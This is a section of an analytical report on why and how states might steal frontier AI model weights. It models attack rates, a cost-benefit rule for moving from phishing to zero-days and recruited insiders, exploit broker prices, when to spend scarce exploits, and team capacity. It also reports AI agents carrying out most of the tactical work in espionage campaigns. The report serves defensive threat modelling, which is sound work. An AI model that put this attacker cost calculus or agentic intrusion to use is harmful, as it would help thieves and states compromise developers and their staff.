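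States want secrecy, so they lean towards targeted attacks even when mass attacks would yield more. Herley points out that mass attacks are easy to notice because they reach so many people, and that they alert defenders everywhere. A spammer can tolerate this, but an intelligence service that hopes to copy each new model as the developer finishes it would lose its access, and therefore the value of all later models, if discovered.

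Herley's reward formula also adds up the value of every success, which is reasonable for bank accounts but not for models. If five developers have equally good models, stealing a second adds little to the value of the first. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, trying once at each developer gives the state a 23% chance of stealing at least one model. The state should therefore spread its attempts to improve its chances of getting one, but it has little reason to steal all five.

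When several AI developers have similar models, a state may be content with whichever is easiest to steal, so a developer's security relative to the others can matter. When one developer is well ahead of the rest, the state wants that developer's model in particular, and only the absolute level of its security counts. The essay *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)* makes this second claim about advanced attackers in general, which is too strong for developers with similar models. It contrasts these attackers with ordinary criminals, who move on when a victim is better protected than its neighbours.

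### Two streams of attack on the same company

A frontier developer is both a famous target and an ordinary company with email accounts, laptops and suppliers. Its attack rate is best written as a sum:

λ = λ₀ + λₜ(V)

Here λ₀ is the background rate of attacks, from attackers who would have hit any similar company, and λₜ(V) is the rate of targeted attacks, which rises with the models' value, V. Steven Bellovin's *Types of Attack* (2012) distinguishes an attacker's skill from how focused the attacker is on a particular victim. The same distinction applies here, so a state's untargeted campaign counts toward λ₀ however skilled its operators are, and one person's clumsy attempt to steal a particular model counts toward λₜ.

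The background rate should depend mainly on how many people use the same software and how cheap the tools are. Collins, Gates and Kataria tested part of this idea in *A Model for Opportunistic Network Exploits*, using worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) released on file-sharing networks between 2003 and 2005. They expected worm writers to prefer the networks with the most users. The number of modified versions of existing worms followed the number of users, but the number of new worms did not. So even market share predicts background attacks imperfectly, and the quality of a company's AI model should matter far less. It may matter a little, because extortionists notice when a successful model makes a company rich and well known.

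Counting background and targeted attempts together hides the change that matters. In the illustration below, a developer faces four background attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of stealing its weights, and one targeted attempt every two years, with a 5% chance. The value of its models then rises fourfold, and we assume the rate of targeted attempts rises in proportion.

| Illustrative case | Background attempts a year | Targeted attempts a year | All attempts a year | Yearly chance of theft |
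|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| Four times the value | 4 | 2 | 6 | 11.3% |
| No lead over open-weight models | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.0% |

From the first row to the second, the number of attempts rises by a third, while the chance of theft becomes more than two and a half times as high. Attackers who single out one target respond fully to the models' value, but an analyst who plotted all attempts against that value would conclude that attackers hardly respond to it.

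Mass and targeted attacks are harder to separate in real data, because one can lead to the other. Collins et al. note that the same person may use mass attacks to gather machines for a later targeted attack. A criminal who breaks into an AI company by accident may also realise whose systems he has entered and offer the access to a government. In FAIR's terms, the contact was random, but the decision to act on it depended on the target's value.

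Language models make such accidents easier to exploit. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers have almost always had to choose between attacking many victims in the same way and tailoring attacks to a few, because tailoring took human labour. They had language models search half a million Enron emails, for roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest services. A language model found over 600 passwords, twice as many as a conventional tool. A thief with access to thousands of companies could use the same method to find which ones held something a state would want.

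In May 2025, Carlini and his co-authors left states out of their analysis because they argued that states already had the resources they needed and that the models of the time would add little. The AI Security Institute has since recorded jumps in cyber capability in April 2026's models. A state could now plausibly tailor an attack to every employee and supplier of a developer, where it once had to pick a handful. As tailoring and sorting become easier, more of the attacks that look like background activity will depend on the value of the developer's models.

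## When is it worth moving from phishing to zero-days and human agents?

A state that has chosen a developer to target must decide how to attack it. It can send deceptive emails to staff (phishing), exploit known flaws that the developer has not yet patched, use a zero-day (a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it), or recruit an insider. The more expensive methods generally succeed more often, so the state has to judge whether the higher chance of success is worth the extra cost. That depends on the model's value, V, so a state can put more effort into each attempt as V rises, even if the number of attempts stays the same.

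### The escalation rule

One attempt with a given method brings the attacker an expected gain of

pV − c − r

where c is the cost of the attempt and r is the expected cost of exposure, meaning the chance that someone discovers the operation and traces it to the state, multiplied by the harm this would do to the state. A rational attacker picks the method with the highest expected gain. If method 2 costs more than method 1 and succeeds more often, it is the better choice when

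V > [(c₂ − c₁) + (r₂ − r₁)] / (p₂ − p₁)

If we set r to zero for now, the state should move up one step when V exceeds the added cost divided by the added success probability. The costs and probabilities in this table are illustrative, and the last column uses the $1.7 billion base case for a stolen model.

| Method | Cost | Chance of success | Best choice once V exceeds | Expected gain at V = $1.7 billion |
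|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | $0.05 million | 2% | $2.5 million | $34 million |
| Known flaws | $0.5 million | 6% | $11 million | $101.5 million |
| Zero-days | $5 million | 20% | $32 million | $335 million |
| Combined human and technical operation | $100 million | 50% | $317 million | $750 million |

The threshold for zero-days, for example, is the extra $4.5 million divided by the extra 14 percentage points, or about $32 million. A model worth $1.7 billion is more than five times the highest threshold. At that value, a state that sent only phishing emails would save $100 million but give up more than $700 million in expected gain.

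The thresholds depend heavily on the success probabilities, which nobody knows well. If every method succeeded only a quarter as often, zero-days would have the 5% chance assumed earlier for a state operation, and all the thresholds would be four times as high, with the last at about $1.27 billion. A model worth $1.7 billion would still clear it, but one worth $1.3 billion, the value implied by a 93-day lead over open-weight models, would barely do so. The difference in success probability between the last two methods matters most. At $1.7 billion, a $100 million operation has to add at least 5.6 percentage points to zero-days' 20% chance of success to be worthwhile.

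Under most plausible figures, then, money alone cannot explain why a state would hold back its strongest methods against a model worth billions. It might hold back because it has too few skilled teams, doubts the model is worth that much, or fears exposure. For the state in the table to stop at zero-days, the combined operation would have to add $415 million to r. If that operation were 40 percentage points more likely to be exposed, exposure would have to cost the state about $1 billion. Diplomatic retaliation and tighter security at every developer might add up to that, but public penalties often fall on intermediaries. SecurityWeek reported that the US government sanctioned seven individuals and entities, including a Russian broker that had bought stolen American exploits and the broker's owner.

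The rule treats the methods as alternatives, but a state can try a cheap one first and pay for a more expensive one only if the first fails. In the example, phishing before the combined operation would raise the total chance of success from 50% to 51% and cut the expected cost by about $2 million. But if a failed attempt alerted the developer and lowered the later operation's chance of success by as little as 1.2 percentage points, phishing first would do more harm than good. A state that badly wants a particular model may therefore avoid phishing its developer. For less valuable targets, states probably continue cheap attempts alongside expensive ones, so a developer that still sees a lot of phishing can't conclude that the attacker lacks better methods.

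### What brokers pay for exploits

An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. Brokers buy zero-day exploits from researchers and sell them to governments, and some brokers publish what they will pay. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, an analysis by a security company, collected the price lists available in early 2026. The most complete list comes from Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates.

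| Target | Crowdfense's listed price |
|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the victim | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone, with no action by the victim | $5 million |
| Chrome browser on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Windows, with no action by the victim | $1 million |
| Enterprise server software | $250,000 to $500,000 |
| Firewalls and routers | $50,000 to $100,000 |

The most expensive entries are full chains, which combine several flaws to take control of a device. The $5 million in the worked example is about right for an operation that needs access to someone's phone, but much too high for one that can start with office equipment. At these prices, a state would pay at most $600,000 for one firewall exploit and one for server software. TrendAI calls exploits for such equipment "affordable enough to burn" and considers them underpriced for the access they give.

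If such an operation cost $1 million in total, including staff, it would be worth choosing over phishing once V reached about $5 million. Exploiting known flaws would then never be the best method at any V, because the state could get a much higher chance of success for only $500,000 more. In general, a state would skip a method if the next one cost little enough for the chance of success it added.

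List prices are offers from buyers, who may pay less. When Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million, the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million, according to SecurityWeek. Between 2022 and 2025, Operation Zero bought eight stolen zero-day exploits for $1.3 million in total, or about $160,000 each. They may have sold for less because they were stolen, and they may have been worse than what the broker advertised for, but the gap is still a reason not to treat the highest advertised price as the going rate.

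An exploit's market price reflects more than the cost of making it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that the price also depends on what the buyer can do with the exploit, how exclusive and reliable it is, and what cheaper alternatives exist. A state with its own researchers may spend less money but use up their time. The buyer also has to pay people to plan the operation, find the weights once inside and copy them out unnoticed.

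Attackers often don't need a zero-day because cheaper routes work. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which attackers first got in through stolen or misused credentials in 22% of breaches, through software flaws, known or unknown, in 20%, and through phishing in 16%. Google counted only 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. These figures mostly cover ordinary intrusions, and Pesoli and colleagues warn that public records miss many of the most advanced ones. The figures fit the lower half of the escalation rule well, since few of the victims held anything worth $32 million to the attacker.

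### What a human agent costs

The clearest recent price for an insider comes from the sale of those eight exploits by Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, his contracts with the broker were worth up to $4 million, of which he received $1.3 million. The department said in a second statement that he admitted the thefts had cost his employer $35 million, about 27 times what the broker paid him.

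An engineer at a frontier AI developer might want far more than the $1.3 million Williams received, but even ten times that amount would be less than 1% of the model's value in the base case. Pay is therefore unlikely to deter a state that can find someone willing to sell. If a combined operation cost $25 million instead of $100 million, the model value that justifies moving to it from phishing would fall from $317 million to about $67 million.

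Finding that person is probably the harder part, and Williams's pay doesn't show how hard it is. An intelligence service has to identify employees with the right access, learn what might persuade them, approach them and then keep the relationship secret. Suppose one in ten accepts, and each of those who refuse has a 20% chance of reporting the approach. If nine people refuse, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 87%. Recruitment may therefore have a low c but a high r, which would make it much less attractive to a state that fears exposure than to one that doesn't.

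The agent also takes risks and may want to be paid for them. Williams received a sentence of more than seven years. The engineer in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Engineer at Defense Contractor who Sold Satellite Secrets* received five years after selling to someone posing as a Russian spy, and a would-be seller can't easily tell such a person from a real buyer.

Public figures on how long recruitment takes are even scarcer than figures on pay. Williams stole and sold components for about three years, and RAND's definitions allow a year for a standard state operation and several years for a top-priority one. None of these figures measures the time from first approach to first delivery. If recruitment takes a year or more, a state has to recruit in advance to steal a model that will lose its lead in four months.

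Less capable attackers can use human sources too. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2026 rated human intelligence and other threats that involve no hacking as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5. They were especially worried about weaknesses in how a developer manages its staff and procedures. Even an amateur may learn something useful by listening to a casual conversation or a conference talk.

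A human method could be the first step on the scale for stealing algorithmic insights, because a willing insider can share them without the technical access usually needed to copy weights. If befriending researchers at conferences cost $0.2 million and had a 10% chance of obtaining a valuable technique, it would be worthwhile once V reached $2 million, which is below the threshold for phishing. Exploiting known flaws would cost more and succeed less often, so the state would have no reason to do it for this purpose.

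### When to spend a scarce exploit

The escalation rule assumes that the attacker can put a price on the exploit it uses. If the attacker already owns the exploit, it has already spent the money, and using the exploit now risks losing the chance to use it again. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014, *PNAS*) models this decision. In the model, an attacker holds a resource, which may be an exploit or an insider, and decides each year whether to use it or wait.

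The answer depends on stakes, stealth and persistence. The stakes are what the attacker would gain by using the resource now. The attacker knows today's stakes, but only the likelihood of different stakes in future. Stealth (S) is the probability that the resource still works next year if the attacker uses it now, and persistence is that probability if the attacker leaves it unused. Axelrod and Iliev write persistence as P, but this report uses Q to avoid confusion with the yearly chance of theft.

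The attacker sets a threshold, T, and uses the resource whenever the stakes, s, reach it. If X is the value of owning the resource, G(T) the average gain when the attacker uses it, and δ the discount on gains a year away, then

X = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + δSX] + Pr(s < T) × δQX

The first term covers years when the stakes are high enough: the attacker gains G(T) and keeps the resource with probability S. The second covers years of waiting, when it gains nothing but keeps the resource with probability Q. Solving for X gives

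X = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − δQ + Pr(s ≥ T) × δ(Q − S)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes X largest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die: each year the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and a gain next year is worth 0.9 of the same gain now.

| Persistence (Q) | Stealth (S) | Use the resource when stakes reach | Value of owning it (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
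| 10% | 5% | 1 (always) | 3.66 |
| 80% | 40% | 3 | 5.77 |
| 100% | 50% | 4 | 7.69 |
| 80% | 60% | 2 | 7.75 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 (always) | 12.50 |

Persistence and stealth both make the resource more valuable, but persistence favors waiting and stealth favors using it sooner. An exploit that will probably stop working soon is best used at once, whatever the stakes. One that is likely to last is worth saving until the stakes are higher, unless it is so stealthy that using it is unlikely to expose it.

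The equation also gives the cost of using an exploit. Using it now brings s and leaves an expected future value of δSX, while waiting leaves δQX, so the attacker should use it when

s > δ(Q − S)X

The right-hand side should be included in c. Suppose an exploit is worth $10 million, has a persistence of 90%, and is half as likely to survive if its owner uses it. Using it then costs 0.9 × 0.45 × $10 million, or about $4 million. A state that can quickly buy a replacement loses at most the replacement's price, so firewall exploits that sell for $100,000 are hardly worth saving.

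Rare, very large stakes make waiting more attractive. If the six possible stakes in the die example were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker with 80% persistence and 40% stealth would wait for a stake of at least 8. It would use the exploit in half of all years, compared with two thirds in the original example. The value of frontier models to a thief is probably skewed in the same way. An intelligence service might therefore leave its best exploits unused against a developer for years, then use several in the month when the developer finishes an exceptional model. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate.

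The model has been tested only weakly. The paper applies it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, which made its persistence low, but it was hidden well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The model implies immediate use, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could. For China's routine industrial espionage, which went ahead when the stakes were only moderate, the paper suggests that the exploits had a short life or that the Chinese expected some targets not to notice. These explanations are plausible, but they infer persistence and stealth partly from the behaviour that the model is meant to explain.

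The model also assumes that the range of likely stakes stays the same from year to year. If AI models keep gaining value, next year's theft may be worth more than this year's, which is another reason to wait. How long a state can wait depends on persistence, which AI is now reducing.

### How AI changes the price of a zero-day

When Axelrod and Iliev wrote, independent researchers had rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years, and an unused exploit for one of those flaws had a persistence close to 100%. In 2026, Pesoli and colleagues report, Mozilla credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in a single version of Firefox, and rated 180 of them high severity. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious flaws disclosed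 by notable organisations in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Not all of these flaws would have been useful to an attacker, but anyone holding an unused exploit for a popular program now runs a much higher risk that a defender will find and fix the flaw it relies on.

Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that more searching for flaws lowers persistence, so owners use exploits sooner and at lower stakes. More searching should also lower prices, because supply rises and each exploit lasts for less time. d'Antoine, who runs the exploit research firm Margin Research, describes a similar change in *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026). She defines a "half-day" as a zero-day that its owner must expect to lose soon because AI models search the affected software so heavily. For a brief period it is as useful as any other zero-day. She expects a volatile market,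 with sudden gluts and shortages, but gives no prices.

Others doubt that all prices will fall. Pesoli and colleagues expect unverified reports of flaws to become cheap while reliable full chains remain expensive. The security vendor AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that premiums for the best exploits have risen from tens of thousands of dollars a decade ago to millions. But most of that increase came before the 2026 models, and Crowdfense's list also predates the release of Mythos Preview, so neither establishes how the new models have affected prices.

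The evidence on the cost of finding flaws is better. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview that produced several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that if this meant 24 to 48 findings, each cost at most $417 to $833. But a finding still has to be confirmed as a real vulnerability and turned into a working attack. When an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, submitted 112 reports about Firefox, Mozilla accepted 22 as real vulnerabilities. In a related experiment, attempts costing about $4,000 produced two crude browser exploits, which worked only because the testers had removed some of the browser's security features. Anthropic has since said that Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser. A state would still need people to make such exploits reliable and hard to detect when used against a particular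 developer.

AI has more clearly reduced the cost of exploiting known flaws. Attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixes, then attack anyone who has not installed it. In 2020, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws, according to the security company Mandiant. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do this. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. It also succeeded with 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* put the cost per exploit at under $2,000. These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and they leave out reaching a target and avoiding detection.

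Cheaper exploits change the thresholds in ways that are not always obvious. In this illustration, AI makes attacks on known flaws cheaper and more successful, makes zero-days cheaper, or does both. Each cell gives the value of V above which a method becomes the best choice.

| Illustrative case | Phishing | Known flaws | Zero-days | Combined operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $2.5 million | $11 million | $32 million | $317 million |
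| Known flaws cost $0.1 million and succeed 10% of the time | Never | $1 million | $49 million | $317 million |
| Zero-days cost $1 million | $2.5 million | Never | $5.3 million | $330 million |
| Both changes | Never | $1 million | $9 million | $330 million |

Better attacks on known flaws raise the value a model must have before zero-days are worth using, because the cheaper method achieves more. Cheaper zero-days make expensive technical attacks worthwhile against targets that few states would have bothered with before. Neither change affects the choice of method for a model worth $1.7 billion, because the combined operation is still the best by a wide margin. AI's effect on exploit prices therefore matters more for ordinary AI companies and a frontier developer's suppliers than for the choice of method against the developer itself.

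Continuous access can also become more expensive even as individual exploits get cheaper. A $5 million exploit that works for a year costs about $420,000 a month, while a $1 million exploit that works for a month costs more than twice that. A state that plans to steal weights only once needs the exploit only once, so the cheaper one is the better buy. A state that wants each new model as the developer finishes it may have to keep buying exploits, unless its first break-in gives it a foothold that no longer depends on the original flaw.

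The LessWrong essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* considers the extreme case in which defenders find every flaw and attackers have no zero-days left, though it acknowledges that each generation of models might instead uncover flaws too intricate for the last one to find. Even partial progress towards eliminating zero-days would make human agents relatively more attractive, because a search of the developer's code can wipe out a stock of exploits overnight but cannot expose an employee who has agreed to help.

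While the change is under way, shorter-lived exploits could raise the attack rate λ even if the value of AI models stayed the same. A state that would once have saved an exploit for a major advance may now use it on an ordinary model before someone patches the flaw. In the earlier example, if persistence fell from 90% to 30% and use still halved the chance of survival, the cost of using the exploit would fall from about $4 million to $1.35 million, even before its owner marked down its value. An analyst who saw attacks on AI developers rise during 2026 and attributed the whole increase to more valuable models would overestimate how strongly states respond to value.

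## How do limited teams and competing targets restrain a state's effort?

A government can believe that a theft is well worth doing and still not attempt it, because the people who could carry it out are busy elsewhere. Skilled teams take years to build, and the teams that could target an AI developer are also needed to target foreign ministries, armed forces and arms makers. The number of teams a state has, and what else they could be doing, therefore affect how much its effort against a developer rises with the value of the developer's models, V.

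### Dividing a fixed number of teams

Suppose a state has a total effort E to divide among several targets, measured in team-years (one skilled team working for a year). If it puts effort e into one target, its chance of success there is

p = 1 − exp(−ae)

where a measures how much each unit of effort helps. With a = 0.1, one team-year gives a 9.5% chance of success, ten give 63% and thirty give 95%, so each extra team-year adds less than the one before. *Adversary-as-Agents* (2026), a study of attacks on wireless networks, uses the same kind of curve. It explains that an attacker's first spending goes to the weakest points and later spending has to overcome stronger protection. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022), which models an attacker with limited resources and several targets, also lets the chance of a breach rise at a shrinking rate.

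The state wants the largest possible total of pV over all its targets. One more unit of effort on a target adds aV exp(−ae) to that total. If this gain were higher at one target than at another, the state could do better by moving a team, so under the best division the gain is the same at every target it attacks. That common gain is the shadow price, μ, which is what one more team-year would be worth in its best other use. Setting aV exp(−ae) equal to μ and solving for e gives

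e = (1/a) ln(aV/μ) if aV > μ

e = 0 otherwise

The state puts no effort into a target if even the first unit would bring in less than μ, where μ is set so that the efforts across all targets add up to E.

Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, traces the formula to Bernard Koopman's work for the US Navy, written up in 1946, on how to divide a search between areas where a submarine or a downed pilot might be. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, gives it in the form above, but with V replaced by the probability that the object is in a particular place.

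Suppose a = 0.1, E = 30 team-years, and the state has three targets: an AI developer worth 100, a foreign ministry worth 50 and an arms supplier worth 10. If it attacks only the developer and the ministry, its efforts against them differ by 10 × ln(100/50), or 6.9 team-years, and add up to 30. The developer therefore gets about 18.5 team-years and the ministry 11.5, and μ is 1.58. The first unit of effort on the supplier would bring in 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than μ, so the state leaves the supplier alone.

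| Illustrative case | Developer (team-years) | Ministry (team-years) | Supplier (team-years) | Shadow price μ | Chance of success at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 18.5 | 11.5 | 0 | 1.58 | 84% |
| Developer worth ten times as much | 30.0 | Almost 0 | 0 | 4.99 | 95% |
| All three worth ten times as much | 18.5 | 11.5 | 0 | 15.8 | 84% |
| Ministry worth ten times as much | 7.0 | 23.0 | 0 | 4.99 | 50% |
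| Original values, twice as many teams | 30.0 | 23.1 | 7.0 | 0.50 | 95% |

A tenfold rise in the developer's value raises the state's effort against it by only about 60%, at which point the state has no more teams to reassign. In general, the state puts all its effort into the most valuable target once that target is worth exp(aE) times as much as the next one, which is about 20 times in this example.

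If all values rise by the same proportion, so does μ, and the division of teams stays the same. An analyst who tracked only the value of the developer's models would wrongly predict more effort against the developer. The analyst would also miss the fall in danger to the developer in the fourth row, where a diplomatic crisis makes the ministry's secrets more valuable and the state moves teams away from the developer, even though its models are worth as much as before.

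This example uses a = 0.1 to keep the arithmetic easy, which makes the chances of success much higher than in earlier examples. If the targets were better defended, with a = 0.01, the same 30 team-years would give at most a 26% chance. The state would then put all its teams on one target if it was at least 35% more valuable than the next. Effort against a well-defended developer might therefore jump when that developer became the most valuable target, and not rise afterwards.

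The formula assumes that the state commits its teams in advance. In practice, a team learns a target's systems slowly and loses much of that knowledge when it moves, and repeated failure suggests that the easy ways in are closed. Both are reasons to divide the teams more evenly among targets. If teams could switch targets immediately and past failures didn't affect the chance of success, the state would do better to send every team against the most valuable target until one succeeded, then move them all to the next.

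The curve may also have the wrong shape for a developer with strong security. Engler notes that the exponential form suits military search but not some other problems, such as prospecting for oil. A small team may have almost no chance against several independent layers of defence, so that only a large effort is worthwhile. A state would then either mount a large operation against such a developer or leave it alone. Developers with equally good models should count as one target in the formula, because a state needs only one of their models.

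### What a team costs

When a state assigns a team to one target, it gives up what the team could obtain elsewhere, which can be worth far more than the team's wages. If the developer's value of 100 represents the $1.7 billion of the earlier base case, a shadow price of 1.58 is about $26 million per team-year.

Limited teams help explain why a state might hold back its strongest methods. When only money was counted, a combined human and technical operation became a better choice than zero-days once V exceeded $317 million. If the operation also took 15 more team-years, at $26 million each, the threshold would rise to about $1.6 billion, close to the model's full value. A state with plenty of money but few teams could reasonably stop at zero-days.

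### How much capacity do states have?

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, according to *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022). Few of them actively engage in cyber operations. *No shortcuts* (Nakayama, 2023), a review of Smeets's book on the subject, lists the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea among those that do.

Smeets argues that an effective force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and a suitable organisation, and that people matter most. Besides hackers, it needs linguists, lawyers, testers and analysts who know the target organisation. He quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks finding a flaw is easier than knowing what an attack tool will encounter and how to handle it. Infrastructure can cost relatively little. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent a little over $95,000 on the infrastructure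 it used against people involved in the 2016 American presidential election. A state therefore can't run more operations simply by hiring programmers or spending more on servers.

Smeets writes mainly about military forces that disrupt an enemy's systems, which is a different job from stealing files. According to a Lawfare review of his book, states are already very well organised for some kinds of espionage but may lag in working out how to use cyber operations offensively. His account probably overstates how hard it is for an established intelligence service to steal a model, though it applies well to a state starting from nothing.

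The clearest evidence that staffing limits a state's hacking is old and comes from the United States. *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show* (Gellman and Nakashima, 2013) reported on a secret budget leaked by Edward Snowden. The budget described GENIE, a $652 million National Security Agency (NSA) project for breaking into foreign networks. In 2011, GENIE had active implants (hidden software that gives remote access) on 68,975 machines, but its 1,870 staff could make full use of only 8,448 of them, or 12%.

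The 231 operations in the article's title, which RAND cites as a sign of the scale of state activity, are a poorer guide to how much a state can steal. The count probably leaves out most espionage, because American agencies defined offensive operations as those meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or computers, and used a separate term, exploitation, for secretly gaining and keeping access. Nearly three quarters of the operations were against top-priority targets, which suggests that a leading power already concentrates its scarce teams, as the model predicts.

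Other published figures are hard to compare. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million. It also cites a statement by Christopher Wray, then FBI director, implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. That number is over 90 times GENIE's staff, so it presumably includes many people who could not take part in a difficult operation. Wray was also addressing the congressional committee that decides the FBI's funding.

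These rough figures suggest that 30 teams is too few for a leading cyber power. If a team has ten people, GENIE alone had about 187 teams. A service of that size has so many other targets that one developer would hardly affect μ. With μ fixed and a = 0.1, each tenfold rise in the developer's value would add 23 team-years, and the value could rise tenfold several times before the service ran short of teams. RAND's figure of more than 100 OC4 operations a year for each top cyber nation also suggests that such a service has more than 30 teams.

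Top-priority operations are much scarcer. RAND writes of only a "handful" by the world's most capable states, and defines them as involving up to 1,000 people each, more than half of GENIE's staff. To target a developer with one, a state would probably have to pass over something it already considers vital, such as a rival's nuclear forces. At this level, a rise in V may change nothing for years and then lead to one very large operation.

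More teams may not make an operation faster. *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's 2021 article in *International Security*, argues that improving the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation tends to worsen the other two. Speed is how soon the operation takes effect, intensity is how severe and widespread the effects are, and control is how far the attacker commands the target system and what happens through it. Maschmeyer (2022) concludes that cyber operations become less attractive as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

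Maschmeyer's study covers operations that manipulate, disrupt or damage systems, and leaves out the collection of information, so its findings may not fully apply to theft. If they did, they would imply a serious restraint on a state trying to steal a model that keeps its lead for four months. A thief wants no visible effects, so intensity matters much less. The trade-off between speed and control probably still applies, because hurried attackers make mistakes that defenders notice. Smeets recounts that Britain's GCHQ broke into the Belgian telephone company Belgacom in stages between 2010 and 2011, getting deeper each time.

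Even for disruptive operations, researchers disagree about the trade-off between speed, control and intensity. Healey (2022) objects that the argument ignores several key factors. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that US Cyber Command gives up speed for control and intensity, so that operations take weeks or months, but attributes this to an organisational approach inherited from the NSA rather than to the technology. If so, a state that badly wanted a short-lived model could speed up its operations by reorganising.

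### Contractors and surges

A state can raise E for a while by hiring contractors or borrowing people from other agencies. Snowden, for example, was a contractor. Gellman and Nakashima report that teams from the FBI, the CIA and Cyber Command worked alongside the NSA's operators, and that the NSA set aside $25.1 million in 2013 to buy software flaws from private companies. American officials believed that hackers employed by the Chinese state also stole and sold defence secrets at night for their own profit. A government could call on such people quickly because they are already trained, but counting state hackers and freelance hackers separately would count some of them twice.

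Only part of any extra capacity would go to the AI developer. Hong shows that with an exponential curve, additional effort spreads evenly over everything the searcher already covers. In the worked example, if the state hired six more teams for a year, three would go to the developer and three to the ministry. A government that wanted all six to work on the developer would be treating it as more valuable than before, and the evidence would be in its orders to its teams rather than the size of its budget.

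New teams may also take longer to form than a model's lead lasts. A state can increase its effort much faster where it already has access. Through GENIE, the agency had entered roughly 60,000 machines that it was not fully using, and it could make more use of them by moving operators from other work. A state that broke into one of a developer's suppliers years ago could similarly assign a full team to that access as soon as it wanted a particular model.

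### Do AI agents lift the ceiling?

If skilled people are the scarce resource, software that does their work eases the shortage just as hiring would. The NSA was already trying this before language models. Its TURBINE system was meant to manage "potentially millions of implants" automatically, so that the number of human operators would no longer limit how many implants the agency could run. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can take over more of the work, including some decisions.

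In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it said was sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included government agencies and technology companies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical operations, with minimal human oversight. Earlier that year, a criminal with limited technical skills had used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, though with more human direction.

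Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covered eight months of misuse of its Claude models. The Straits Times reported that AI had executed or orchestrated most of the operations in it, often through several agents working together, and that humans were frequently overseers. In one campaign, a group whose methods resembled those of the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard used AI at nearly every stage.

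GTG-1002's figure of 80% to 90% covers only the tactical operations AI carried out, and Smeets's list of testers, analysts, planners and lawyers suggests that tactical work is far from the whole job. If AI did 90% of all the work in an operation, the same staff could run ten times as many operations. If tactical work were 40% of the labour and AI did 90% of that part, each operation would still need 64% of the original labour, and the same staff could run only 56% more operations. The table applies both assumptions to the worked example.

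| Illustrative case | Total capacity (team-years) | Developer | Ministry | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents | 30 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| AI does 90% of tactical work only | 47 | 25.6 | 18.7 | 2.6 |
| AI does 90% of all work | 300 | 110 | 103 | 87 |

In the last row, the developer is worth ten times as much as the supplier but attracts only 26% more effort. When labour is abundant, a state can attack nearly every target thoroughly, so its effort hardly depends on a target's value. Even moderate gains lead a state to attack targets that were not worth a human team's time, which could include a frontier developer's smaller suppliers.

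If attacks rise as models improve, the increase is hard to interpret. Better models are worth more to a thief, but they can also do more of the work of an attack, which would increase attacks on AI developers even if the models' value, V, stayed the same. OpenAI's safety framework covers this second effect. Jackson and colleagues report that a model reaches the framework's "High" level of cyber risk if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations.

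There is good reason to doubt that AI has already multiplied any state's capacity by ten. Both accounts come from Anthropic, which sells the models involved and sees only how people use them. Its September report covered attackers who had used Claude, so the finding that AI did much of their work partly reflects how Anthropic chose the cases. The finding doesn't show what share of all state operations depends on AI.

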